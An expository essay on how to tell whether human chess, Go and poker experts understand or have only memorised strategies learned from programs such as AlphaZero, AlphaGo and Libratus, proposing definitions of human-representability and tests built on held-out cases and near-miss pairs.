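# Understanding or memorising a machine's strategy: definitions and tests for human experts

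## How experts learn from machines that outplay them

Computer programs now play chess, Go, poker and several other games better than any person, and professional players study with them. *How AI changed the way Go players think* (Digital Watch, March 2026) reported that Go professionals train every day with programs such as KataGo, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, picks the program's preferred move more than 37% of the time. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared professional games from 1980 to 2026 and found that the unsettled parts of the board have depended on one another more strongly since 2016, the year a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. An expert who plays like the machine may understand why its moves are right or may only remember them, and it is hard to tell which because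 both can produce the same move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gave four leading grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had found a strong plan. In one position White is a pawn down, and AlphaZero pushes a pawn near its own king to g4. The grandmaster given this puzzle also chose g4, and would have received full credit on a test that marked only the first move. In AlphaZero's analysis, the white queen then goes to g2 if Black moves the f-pawn one square, or to f2 if Black moves the g-pawn. In both cases White follows with a slow pawn advance while Black has nothing active to do. The grandmaster had seen the general plan and could explain why Black had no counterplay, but had missed the queen's move to g2: "it didn't occur to me".

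A second player who looked up the solution to this puzzle last week and remembers it would also answer g4. The difference between the two players begins to show only when Black replies. The grandmaster then has a plan to follow, even if it isn't quite AlphaZero's, but the second player has nothing to guide the next move unless the solution included that reply.

A *machine strategy* is a rule, either explicit or implicit in a program or network, that gives a choice for every situation in some task. An *output* is the machine's choice, line of play or evaluation in one situation. *Memorisation* means storing outputs and recalling them when the same or a similar-looking situation comes up. *Internalisation* means understanding what the machine's choices depend on, well enough to choose well without the machine in situations the expert has never studied.

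### Databases and networks

How much a student has to work out alone depends on what the machine shows, and an *endgame database* shows the least. Also called a tablebase, it lists the exact result of every chess position with a few given pieces. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built one for king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase, a chess software company, he generated every legal position, about 1.9 million of them, and worked backwards from the checkmates. He first marked the positions where the stronger side can give mate at once, then those where every defensive move leads to one of the marked positions, and so on until each position had its distance to mate. A player who looks up a position learns the result and the moves that preserve it, but not why those moves work.

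People can still learn from an endgame table. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with queen against rook. His opponent was Belle, a chess program equipped with Thompson's table for this ending. Under the rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne gave up after 45, according to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*. He prepared better for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, according to Rubery's newspaper column, *Mark Rubery Chess*. The last sixteen moves of that win repeatedly use zugzwang, in which the side to move would be better off passing. That looks more like a method than remembered moves, though two games are weak evidence. Thompson's later table for two bishops against a knight showed that a defensive set-up named after Kling and Horwitz loses, the magazine EG reported. This overturned an old belief about the ending,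 but players had to work out for themselves why the set-up loses.

A *self-taught network with search*, such as AlphaZero, gives the student a move, an evaluation and some lines of play. AlphaZero's design is based on that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which, unlike AlphaZero, was first trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's parts.

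The *policy* gives each legal move a probability. AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves, and it was right 57% of the time in positions outside its training data. The *evaluation* is a single number for how good a position is. AlphaGo's value network produces it by predicting the winner, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). In a game without draws, a value v corresponds to a *win probability* of (1 + v)/2, so 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

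*Search* means looking ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) compares it to the look-ahead that many players do in their heads. AlphaGo plays out many imagined continuations, choosing at each step the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the move's average evaluation so far. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits, so the program first explores moves to which the policy gives a high probability and gradually shifts to moves with a high Q. When a continuation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it partly with the value network and partly by playing the game out quickly to the end, then uses the result to update Q for each move along the path. After the last continuation, it plays the move it has visited most.

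Researchers measure overall playing strength with an *Elo rating*, a number calculated from results against rated opponents. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. On the scale that Silver and colleagues used, a player rated 230 points above an opponent has a 79% chance of winning. A rating rises when a player wins more, whatever the cause, so a player who memorises longer openings can gain as many points as one who learns to judge positions better.

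### Why an evaluation is not a reason

An evaluation reduces everything relevant about a position to one number, and nobody can recover those details from the number. In another puzzle from the grandmaster study, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by playing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to e3, the natural developing move. A student who compares the two evaluations learns that g5 is better and by how much, but not why.

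Schut and colleagues explain the move by its effect on the black pawn, which it provokes to h6. There the pawn has weakened the cover of Black's king, and in one critical line White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. With the pawn still on its original square, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster, after seeing the analysis, also credited the provoked pawn move, but because it spoils Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn and gives White's own pawns a target. Both explanations fit the machine's evaluation, and we cannot tell from the evaluation which effect did more to raise it.

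DeepMind's researchers also found memorisation in the machine. When they first trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the results of those games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Comparing errors on studied positions with errors on *held-out cases*, test situations that the learner did not see while studying, was enough to detect the memorisation without looking inside the network. The same comparison can detect memorisation in people.

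### Move 37

Nearly everyone in this field tells the story of move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 10 March 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers had always taught that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players thought the operator had made a mistake. His colleague Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where many people in the room, including some who had helped build the program, could not explain the move and spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind it.

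Accounts of move 37 usually include a figure of one in ten thousand, which Google Arts & Culture explains as AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. The figure therefore comes from the policy. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high average evaluation in the search to overcome so low a starting probability. Google DeepMind's history of the program, *AlphaGo*, gives the same figure for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win of the match. The figure shows that both moves were surprising but doesn't explain why they were good.

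Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now "part of Go knowledge". That could mean that strong players know which surroundings make the move work, or just that they know AlphaGo once played it and it worked.

### Solvers and rule learners

Poker players need a different kind of program to learn from, because a player who always acts the same way with the same cards reveals those cards. A *poker solver* therefore produces a table of how often to take each action. For example, the entry for one hand in one situation might be to bet 70% of the time and check 30% (invented numbers). The solver chooses the frequencies so that even an opponent who knows them all gains as little as possible. Each entry makes sense only alongside the others, because a bluff works only if the player often makes the same bet with a strong hand.

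Libratus, the program with which Noam Brown and his colleagues beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, made enormous bets, sometimes putting everything it had into a pot of 100 or 200 dollars. Good players had neglected such overbets because they associated them with bad players who go all-in for no reason. At the end of each day the researchers gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, including those opponents would not normally see, and the professionals still lost. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, but Brown, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues also print, says they work only in the right spots and with the right balance of hands. A player can copy the size of a bet without learning that balance, which depends on how the strategy plays other hands.

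A *rule learner* turns examples into a short program that a person can read. For noughts and crosses, it might produce the rule "take a square that gives you two lines, each one mark short of complete". None of the other machines gives the student a written account of what the choice depends on. A student may still recite the rule without understanding it well enough to spot the right square, and a long enough program may be no easier to learn from than a table.

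### What copying leaves out

People who ask whether experts understand a machine's strategy or have only memorised it mostly worry about how those experts will play without the machine. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026), an essay on the amateur Go world, warns that players misjudge how helpless they will be when they cannot see the machine's answer. In the discussion below it, one reader describes chess players who memorise long computer lines and flounder as soon as the game departs from those lines. Another compares a Go engine's move to an answer without a proof, because recognising that a move is good once the engine has shown it does not teach anyone to find the next one. Silver and colleagues report a small example of recognising a better move in hindsight. In an informal game, the European champion Fan Hui answered AlphaGo with one move, but in his commentary afterwards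 he preferred the move AlphaGo had predicted.

These are players' impressions. One commenter objects that masters have always invented openings that others adopted without much understanding. That seems right, but a human master can at least answer questions about the opening.

Experts who only copy a machine also cannot tell when it is wrong, and even very strong programs sometimes are. One example in the same discussion is KataGo, which has misjudged Go positions with circular groups of stones, a weakness that a human player has exploited against a live program. In medicine, where the stakes are higher, Schut and colleagues argue that doctors would gain more from the rationale behind a superior diagnostic system than from its diagnoses alone, because they could then build on the knowledge themselves.

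Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, shows how a player can carry a machine's idea further. He played against Diplodocus, a Meta program for the version of the game in which players may not talk, and saw it give up home territory, which people would defend, to seize regions that were easier to hold. Zijlstra now heads for those regions when he is under attack and seeks alliances that will help him reach them. He still declines to play the program's full opening as Germany, because it stakes everything on one ally. In an account printed by Dharna and colleagues, he says the idea kept him level with the program for a long time in one tournament. He adapted the program's choices to his own tolerance for risk, which is hard to do with moves one has only memorised.

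### Two terms without a settled meaning

Neither "human-representability" nor "solution geometry" is an established term in the literature. The closest existing idea to human-representability comes from Schut and colleagues, who draw two overlapping sets, H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows, and look for teachable ideas in the part of M outside H. H covers what people already know, but it is often more useful to ask what a person could manage. Here, a machine strategy is *human-representable* if a person can carry it out to within a stated loss, with human memory and thinking time and no machine at hand. *Loss* is how much worse a choice is than the best one, by the machine's evaluation or by exact calculation. The allowance for loss matters a good deal, because nobody can memorise 1.9 million positions, but a grandmaster might well be able to remember a method that wins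 with queen against rook a few moves more slowly than the table.

*Solution geometry* is the pattern of which differences between situations change the right choice and which do not. The queen sacrifice is good with Black's pawn on h6 but loses with the pawn on h7. These positions form a *near-miss pair*, two situations that look alike but require different choices. A player who has only memorised how the position looks will be tempted to sacrifice in both, while one who knows the solution geometry will check the pawn first.

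## When a machine strategy can fit in a human mind

In 1977 two strong chess players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with queen against rook while a program defended using moves from Ken Thompson's endgame table. Masters can normally win this ending against any human opponent, and every position the two men faced could be won, but they repeatedly failed. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, report that the program kept moving the rook away from its king, which players learn never to do. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind this defence, but Thompson could tell them only that the moves were in the table.

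Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, took the episode as a warning. Most work on machine learning aimed to make a program's information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) considered the further aim of making that information understandable to people. He called the range of programs that meet this aim the *human window*.

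### Between the table and the search

*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes Michie's description of a range of equally correct programs "differing according to the balance struck between calculation and memory". A table needs a great deal of memory and almost no calculation, while a program that is given only the rules of chess and searches to the end of the game needs the reverse. Van Emden and Vellino place four programs for queen against rook on this scale.

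| Program | Work for each move | Can a person follow it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with a move for every position | One look-up | No | Yes, from a printed copy |
| Rules that give a move for each class of positions | Classify the position | Yes, if the classes make sense to people | Yes |
| Rules that give a goal for each class, followed by a search for that goal | Classify, then search a short way | Yes | Yes |
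| Search to the end of the game | Search a very long way | Yes | No |

The human window is where the last two columns overlap. Programs that search for a goal fall within it because an expert has divided the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Search trees grow exponentially with depth, so several short searches need much less computation than one long one. With ten choices at each step, a twelve-step tree ends in a trillion positions, while three four-step trees end in a total of 30,000.

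Even 10,000 positions are too many for a person to search. Michie and Johnston estimate that people make about 18 mental discriminations a second and hold about seven items in short-term memory, though such figures may be off by around 50%. At one discrimination per position, a four-step tree of 10,000 positions would take more than nine minutes, and the twelve-step tree more than 1,700 years. A player who works towards a goal therefore also needs to know which few moves are worth considering.

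The table holds its place on this scale only if we define what people can carry out generously. Anyone can look up a move in a book the size of a telephone directory, though not during a tournament game. Michie and Johnston put Thompson's table at about four million positions, roughly twice ChessBase's count.

Michie cared so much about whether people could follow a program because he was mainly concerned with supervision. In the 1970s the Hoogovens steel company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators on to step in if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was working well, and after they had learned not to, they failed to act when they should have. A supervisor needs to follow the machine's decisions, which is easier than producing decisions alone, as a chess player has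 to.

### Bounds on a rule's size and cost

Michie did not say exactly where the human window begins and ends. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, proposed limits for one kind of strategy, the logic program, which is a list of if-then statements (*clauses*) that a computer can run. They first defined the *explanatory effect* of a learned program on a group of people. This is the group's average accuracy on new cases after briefly studying an explanation based on the program, minus the accuracy people reach by studying examples unaided. The effect is positive if the explanation helped and negative if it did harm.

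Their *cognitive window* consists of two conditions. The first concerns the number of programs a learner might have to choose between. Suppose clauses come in m patterns, each with a conclusion and at most j conditions, and there are p terms to fill the slots. One clause can then take up to m × p^(1+j) forms. If people in the group can take in at most n clauses, the bound is

B = m^n × p^((1+j)n).

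Ai and colleagues predict that an explanation will do harm if the program comes from a space of possible programs larger than B. One of their learning systems builds clauses from four patterns, each with two conditions. If it had six terms, a number chosen here for illustration, it could form 864 clauses, about 746,000 two-clause programs and about 645 million three-clause programs.

If the same formula gives the size of the program's own space, that space exceeds B exactly when the program has more than n clauses. The formula doesn't supply n, so researchers have to estimate it from the people they are studying.

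The second condition concerns the cost of using the program. A variable counts as 1, a constant as 1 for each character, and a statement as 1 plus the cost of its parts. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares and counts as 9, so the statement "this board is a win in two by move X" has a cost of 1 + 9 + 1 = 11. The cost of answering a question is the total for everything the program evaluates on the lowest-cost route to an answer. Ai and colleagues compare this with the cost of a solution that uses the fewest basic terms possible. If the learned program's cost is no lower, they predict that explaining the program won't help.

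They illustrate this with two programs that win at noughts and crosses. MIGO's only basic terms are making a move and recognising a won game. To win in two moves, it has to examine the opponent's replies to find a move that lets it win whatever the reply. MIPlain has a third term, the *pair*, which means two marks in a line whose remaining square is empty. Its rule is to move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. The opponent then cannot win on the next move and can block only one of your pairs.

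MIPlain requires less mental computation than MIGO for wins in two or three moves, but the same amount for immediate wins, so the window predicts no benefit there. In trials with a disguised version of the game, explanations helped one group with two-move wins but made it worse at three-move wins.

I doubt the measure of mental effort more than the idea behind it. Counting pairs takes some work, but Ai and colleagues ignore the steps inside a basic term and score it like an ordinary statement. That is reasonable for pairs, which people can see at a glance, but it would badly underestimate the effort required by a term like "position in which the rook's side is lost".

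### What the machine knows and people don't

Schut and colleagues look for ideas to teach in M−H, the part of the machine's knowledge (M) that lies outside human knowledge (H). This distinction is useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't specify whose knowledge makes up H. H could be what one grandmaster knows, what any living player knows, or what is in the chess literature. It is also unclear how well a person must know an idea for it to count. The grandmaster who pushed the pawn to g4 knew why Black had no counterplay but missed the queen move in AlphaZero's plan, and the distinction doesn't settle whether that plan was already in H.

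M−H also mixes ideas that people haven't learned yet with ideas that nobody could ever use unaided. Schut and colleagues need to separate the two when they choose what to teach, but subtracting H from M can't do it. To separate them, we need to know what people are capable of and how closely they must match the machine.

### A definition in four parts

Michie's window, the bounds of Ai and colleagues and the M−H picture each supply part of a definition that none of them states in full. The following synthesis combines them. A machine strategy is human-representable for

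- a population of people,
- a range of situations, together with how often each one arises,
- a budget of memory and thinking time, and
- a tolerated loss, ε,

if there is some rule that people in the population can learn and carry out within the budget, without a machine, and whose average loss over the range is no more than ε. In symbols, the rule r must satisfy

Σ w(x) × [v(best choice in x) − v(r's choice in x)] ≤ ε,

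where x runs over the situations, w(x) is the share of the time that x arises, and v is the value of a choice, so the difference in square brackets is the loss in x. The choices that count are those people actually make with the rule, including their slips.

Changing any of the four parts can change the answer. Berliner and Day had a method that was good enough against human defenders, but it failed against Thompson's table, where they met positions that human defenders rarely allow. The range of situations had changed while their knowledge and thinking time stayed the same.

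The definition does not require a rule to choose the machine's moves. A rule may choose different moves and still lose very little, which seems right for a player who wants to win. But if ε is large, an old human method can pass even though nobody has learned anything from the machine. To show that people can learn something new from the machine, researchers should set ε below the loss of the best method the population already uses. This gives M−H a measurable counterpart, the improvement that people could still make within their budget.

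One rule that one group of people uses successfully is enough to prove that a strategy is representable. It is much harder to prove that a strategy isn't representable, because even if every rule tried so far has failed, somebody may still find a better one.

### A rule and its exceptions

In an invented example, a game has 1,000 equally common situations, and in each one the player must either attack or defend. The rule "attack if you have more pieces nearby" is right in 940 of them. In 40 of the other 60, following the rule lowers the player's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and in the remaining 20 it lowers it by 50 points. The player must remember three items for the rule and four for each exception, because an exception includes both how to recognise the situation and what to do in it.

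| What the player remembers | Items of memory | Average loss, in points | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 3 | 1.08 | 50 |
| The rule and the 20 costly exceptions, one by one | 83 | 0.08 | 2 |
| The rule and all 60 exceptions, one by one | 243 | 0 | 0 |
| The rule and one condition that covers the 20 costly exceptions | 7 | 0.08 | 2 |

Perfect play requires memorising 243 items, 240 of which cover exceptions that make up 6% of the situations. A player who can tolerate an average loss of 0.1 points needs only 83 items. That is still a lot to remember, and most of these exceptions will look like ordinary cases in which attacking is right.

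The last row is possible only if the damaging exceptions have something in common. Perhaps attacking fails in all 20 because the player's own king is exposed in a way that it isn't in any other situation. A player who knows the solution geometry can then learn one extra condition instead of memorising 20 positions. If the 20 exceptions have nothing in common that a person can recognise, the player has to memorise them or accept the loss.

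The average can also mislead when an opponent knows the player's rule. The opponent will aim for the 20 positions where the rule fails badly, so they will come up much more often than 2% of the time. Someone who expects such opponents should account for this in the range of situations or also set a limit on the largest loss.

### Poker rules short enough to remember

Poker players face this trade-off whenever they study a solver, because the strongest programs store their strategies in huge files that nobody can read. In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) looked for rules that work for people who can remember only a few features of a strategy. They generated many versions of a poker game, each with randomly chosen probabilities for the cards players hold. They solved these games and used the solutions to train algorithms that had to perform well on games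 with new probabilities. From the results they drew several new rules, which they describe as easy for people to use.

Standard poker arithmetic shows why a short rule loses something. A player who bluffs by betting 50 into a pot of 100 risks 50 to win 100, so the bluff breaks even if the opponent folds one time in three. This suggests an easily remembered rule that a player facing a half-pot bet should continue with the best two thirds of their hands. The rule depends only on the size of the bet.

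Suppose the opponent's cards are so strong that only 10% of these bets are bluffs, and the player holds a hand that can beat only a bluff. Calling wins 150 one time in ten and loses 50 the other nine, for an average loss of 30, while folding loses nothing more. Under the rule, the player should still call if the hand is among their best two thirds. A player could avoid this mistake by also considering which hands the opponent is likely to have, but that means remembering more and working out more at the table.

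A rule can be improved without making it longer. In *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019) used machine learning to find another simple rule, and they report that it performs significantly better than the best earlier one. They too say that players can easily apply it. The loss that players must accept for a given amount of memory therefore depends partly on how well researchers have searched for rules. Measuring the loss people actually incur would require watching them use the rule, because people can misjudge an opponent's likely hands, while a program that applies the rule perfectly does not.

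### Having a strategy, explaining it and using it in time

A strategy can be representable before anyone has learned it. Walter Browne probably had no adequate method in his first attempt against Belle, but his win in the rematch suggests that he was able to learn one. The definition concerns what people could learn, so researchers must test a particular player to find out whether that player has learned a strategy.

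A player may know a machine's strategy without being able to explain it. Ai and colleagues mention research in which programs learned rules from recordings of pilots and crane operators, whose skills are easier to use than to describe. In their own work on games, they assume that people can put the rules they use into words. That assumption seems safe for noughts and crosses, but a Go professional may judge a position well and explain the judgement poorly. A test that marks only explanations would underrate such a player.

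A person can also explain a strategy perfectly and be unable to use it. "Choose a move after which you can win whatever your opponent does" is a correct rule for any won chess position, and a beginner can understand it. But to follow it in most positions, the beginner would have to search much too far ahead.

Whether a person can use a rule also depends on the time available. Michie and Johnston estimate that people take about two seconds to reach a *chunk*, a group of items stored together in long-term memory, and can then recall about three of its items per second. A rule with ten separately stored steps would therefore take 20 seconds to recall. If practice joins the steps into one chunk, recall takes a little over five seconds. The same person could use the rule in a slow game at first, but in a fast game only after practice. By the four-part definition, the strategy is representable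 within the slow game's time limit before it is representable within the fast game's.

### Strategies with no short description

Some strategies may be impossible to shorten. If a task has 1,000 situations with two choices in each, there are 2^1000 possible strategies but fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so nearly all the strategies need descriptions of at least 100 bits. Someone who had to learn one of them exactly could do little better than memorise it case by case.

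This argument is correct for strategies picked at random, but perfect play in chess has a short description because the rules are short. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that a program to search the whole game would need only around 10,000 bytes of code, although there are about 10^50 legal positions and the search would never finish in practice. A more serious objection is that some strategies may have no description that is both short enough to remember and quick enough to use. I know of no general argument against this, and it may well be true of perfect play in chess or Go.

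One reply is to accept an approximation. Michie and Johnston were willing to give up some performance to make machines easier to understand, and keeping the poker rules short makes them somewhat less accurate. The loss varies by task. In the example with 60 exceptions, a three-item rule lost about one point on average, but in another game every short rule might lose 20 points and be of little use to a professional.

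A program can also be compact and still be hard for people to understand. In early work on chess endgames, researchers used a learning program called ID3 to produce *decision trees*, which classify a position through a series of questions about it. The researchers carefully chose the board features used in the questions, but Ai and colleagues report that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees because they were so complex. A program can therefore lie between a table and a full search and still fall outside the human window.

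New vocabulary can shorten a strategy without any loss. MIGO and MIPlain both win at noughts and crosses, but the word "pair" lets a player count lines on the board instead of searching through the opponent's replies. Other games may have useful concepts that no player has named. Researchers have looked for them in concept vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that they take to represent single ideas.

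However, a new word helps only if people can learn to recognise what it describes. We could call a position "green" if the queen's side wins according to Thompson's table. The rule "always move to a green position" would be very short, but nobody could use it without the table, because all the difficulty would lie in recognising green positions. The word "pair" does help, because anyone can learn to see a pair in a few minutes. For a less obvious concept, the budget should include the time it takes to learn, and the loss should include the mistakes people make in recognising it.

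## What separates understanding from memory

Even when people can learn a machine's strategy, a particular player may only have memorised it. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what someone who understands a strategy can do that someone who only remembers it cannot. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, observes that recent philosophers have largely come to treat understanding as an ability. This view is useful to experimenters because they can test an ability by setting tasks that require it.

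### Abilities that a test could look for

According to the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills, a person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. For example, a player who understands why the queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 can explain the pawn's role and work out that the sacrifice loses with the pawn on h7. A player who has only heard from a trainer that "it works because of the pawn" has a true belief about the reason, but may not be able to do either.

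James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if one thing had been different and the rest had stayed the same. A tester could move the pawn, take a rook off the board or give Black an extra move, and ask each time whether the sacrifice still works. However, a player who calculates quickly could answer by analysing every changed position from scratch, and a player with an engine could use it to find the answers.

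Henk de Regt's criterion is harder to meet by calculation. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences in outline, without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see, without solving an equation, that heating it in a closed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and so raises the pressure. A chess player who meets this standard might say, before calculating any particular line, that exchanging queens would help Black.

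The same idea applies to experts who rely on computers. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands the phenomenon if she knows what kind of result to expect and how to use the computer to get an exact one. Someone who knows only which button starts the program understands very little. A Go player who studies with KataGo could be in either position, and asking the player to predict roughly what the program would recommend before switching it on would show which.

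### Storing less and producing more

Wilkenfeld's earlier paper, *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), defines understanding something as being able to manipulate a mental representation of it. Which representations count depends on the practical results. *Understanding as Compression* also considers how much a person has to store.

Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof in logic so that he could write it out faster in an exam. If he had forgotten one step in the middle, even an easy one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the proof's structure and a few general methods, and rebuilds the steps from those. Wilkenfeld concludes that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that the first can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation.

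He measures length by *minimum description length*, which adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves over. If H is the hypothesis and D the data, the total is

L(H) + L(D | H),

and the hypothesis has compressed the data if this total is smaller than the length of the data listed one by one. In the invented game with 1,000 situations, a player who stores every situation separately, at four items each, needs 4,000 items, while one who stores the attacking rule and its 60 exceptions needs 243. A player who also finds the one condition that covers the 20 costly exceptions needs seven items for the rule and the condition and 160 for the other 40 exceptions, or 167 in all. All three players play perfectly. By Wilkenfeld's measure, the third understands the game best.

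This seems unfair to people with very good memories, who don't need to compress anything. Wilkenfeld replies that a person can store the same thing in both memorised and compressed form. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, for example, and can also rebuild it by repeated addition. A right answer on a studied position is therefore no evidence either way about whether the player understands it.

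A harder problem is that the shortest description may be the wrong one. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A much more complicated curve that passes close to the points may describe them more briefly than the quadratic plus its 22 errors, and he accepts that the complicated curve gives more understanding of those points alone. But it will predict new points less accurately, because it also fits the random scatter. A chess student can make the same mistake. If White happens to have castled queenside in every studied position where the sacrifice works, the student may learn to look at the castling and ignore the pawn.

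Freeborn guards against this by requiring that the compressed pattern persist in new data from the same source. His account of *systematic understanding*, designed for machines as well as people, has four conditions. The person or machine must have an adequate internal model of the thing it understands. The model must track the property in question without memorising it, its parts must have stable links to the parts of the thing, and it must allow predictions to be derived from it. He treats pure memorisation as one end of a scale and places most real learners somewhere between the two ends.

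Freeborn also proposes changing features that should make no difference and testing whether the predictions stay the same. He presents this as a necessary condition, but it clearly isn't sufficient, because a player who sacrifices the queen in every position would pass. The tester also has to change features that should make a difference and see whether the player's choice changes too.

### Why no finite test is conclusive

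People show all of these abilities through their answers or moves. According to a four-step philosophical argument, no collection of answers can prove that a person understands.

1. Every test has a finite number of questions.
2. Any finite set of answers fits many different rules, which disagree about the questions that nobody asked.
3. One way to produce all the right answers is to look each of them up in a stored table.
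4. Someone who understands and someone who looks things up can therefore give the same answers on any test, and their answers alone won't show which is which.

The second step comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. All of this person's sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke doubted whether any fact about the person, even one hidden in the mind, settles which of the two they meant. The argument here depends only on the weaker point that their past answers don't settle it.

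In a game with 1,000 situations and two choices in each, a player who answers correctly in 100 situations is untested in the other 900. The player's answers therefore fit 2^900 strategies, or about 10^271, only one of which is right in every situation.

The third step comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and gives its next line. The machine would pass any test of that length, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

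Block's machine could never exist, because its list would be far too long, but one already exists for a small enough task. Thompson's table for queen against rook gives the correct result of every position, and nobody thinks the table understands the ending.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that answers cannot *prove* understanding. The same reasoning applies to every general claim based on evidence, since a finite set of measurements also fits many possible laws of physics. Wilkenfeld raises Kripke's worry about a person whose rule agrees with ours up to some large number and then differs, but he does not claim to solve it. He thinks it would still be useful to know which people are, as far as anyone can tell, following the same pattern as we are.

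Tests sometimes miss real differences between how a machine behaves and how people expect it to behave. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes CLIP, a program that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, a mistake that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. The researchers could explain it after they looked inside the network and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook conclude that testers should study how such a system works inside, because it has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

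Nobody can examine a chess player's brain in that way, but we know that it cannot hold a very large table.

### What a limited memory rules out

Suppose that a task has a million equally likely positions. A player has stored the right choice for 50,000 of them and guesses right 20% of the time in the rest. If s is the share of positions that the player has stored and g is the chance of a correct guess, the expected share of right answers is

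s + (1 − s) × g.

On a test of 100 positions drawn at random, the player can expect about 5 right answers from memory and 19 from guessing, or 24 in total. Chance will usually move the score by four or five points in either direction. A score of 60 would come up less than once in a trillion such tests, so a player who scores 60 must be doing something other than remembering and guessing.

To expect a score of 60 from memory and guessing, the player would need to memorise half a million positions. At one position a minute for eight hours a day, that would take almost three years, even if the player never forgot one. Block's argument allows a table of any size, but a person doesn't have the time or memory to build one this large.

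The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that all positions are equally likely. If some are more common than others, as in chess, where the same opening positions recur often, a small table can cover a large share of the test. If the 50,000 stored positions made up half of those on the test, memory and guessing alone would produce an average score of 60. A tester can avoid this by using only held-out cases, on which the same player would expect to score 20.

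The format of the test also matters. If each position offers two choices, guessing is right half the time, so the player with 50,000 stored positions can expect to score 52 or 53 out of 100. A score of 60 would be only slightly better than usual.

A high score on new positions may have nothing to do with the machine. A player who has stored 50,000 positions must be right in about 58% of the others to score 60. A strong player might have managed that before seeing the machine's choices. To show that the player learned from the machine, a researcher needs a score from before the study began, or a comparable group that did not study.

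### Recall by resemblance

The calculation also assumes that a stored position helps only when exactly the same position comes up. Research on how people sort things into categories gives good reason to doubt this. In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an *exemplar theory*, in which people store individual examples and judge a new case by its similarity to them. On this view, someone can recognise an unfamiliar dog because it looks like dogs they have seen, without knowing a rule for what makes something a dog.

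Matching new positions to similar stored ones can raise the score a great deal. Suppose each of the 50,000 stored positions resembles ten that the player has never seen, with no overlap between these groups, and the right choice for a stored position is also right for its ten lookalikes. The player can now handle 550,000 of the million positions and guesses in the other 450,000. The expected score is 55 + 9, or 64. That is higher than the score that seemed to rule out memory, though the player still doesn't know why any of the choices are right.

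A few misleading lookalikes would not reveal the problem either. If one in ten lookalikes needs a different choice, the expected score falls only from 64 to 59. Near-miss pairs are uncommon in a random test, so an experimenter who wants them has to add them deliberately.

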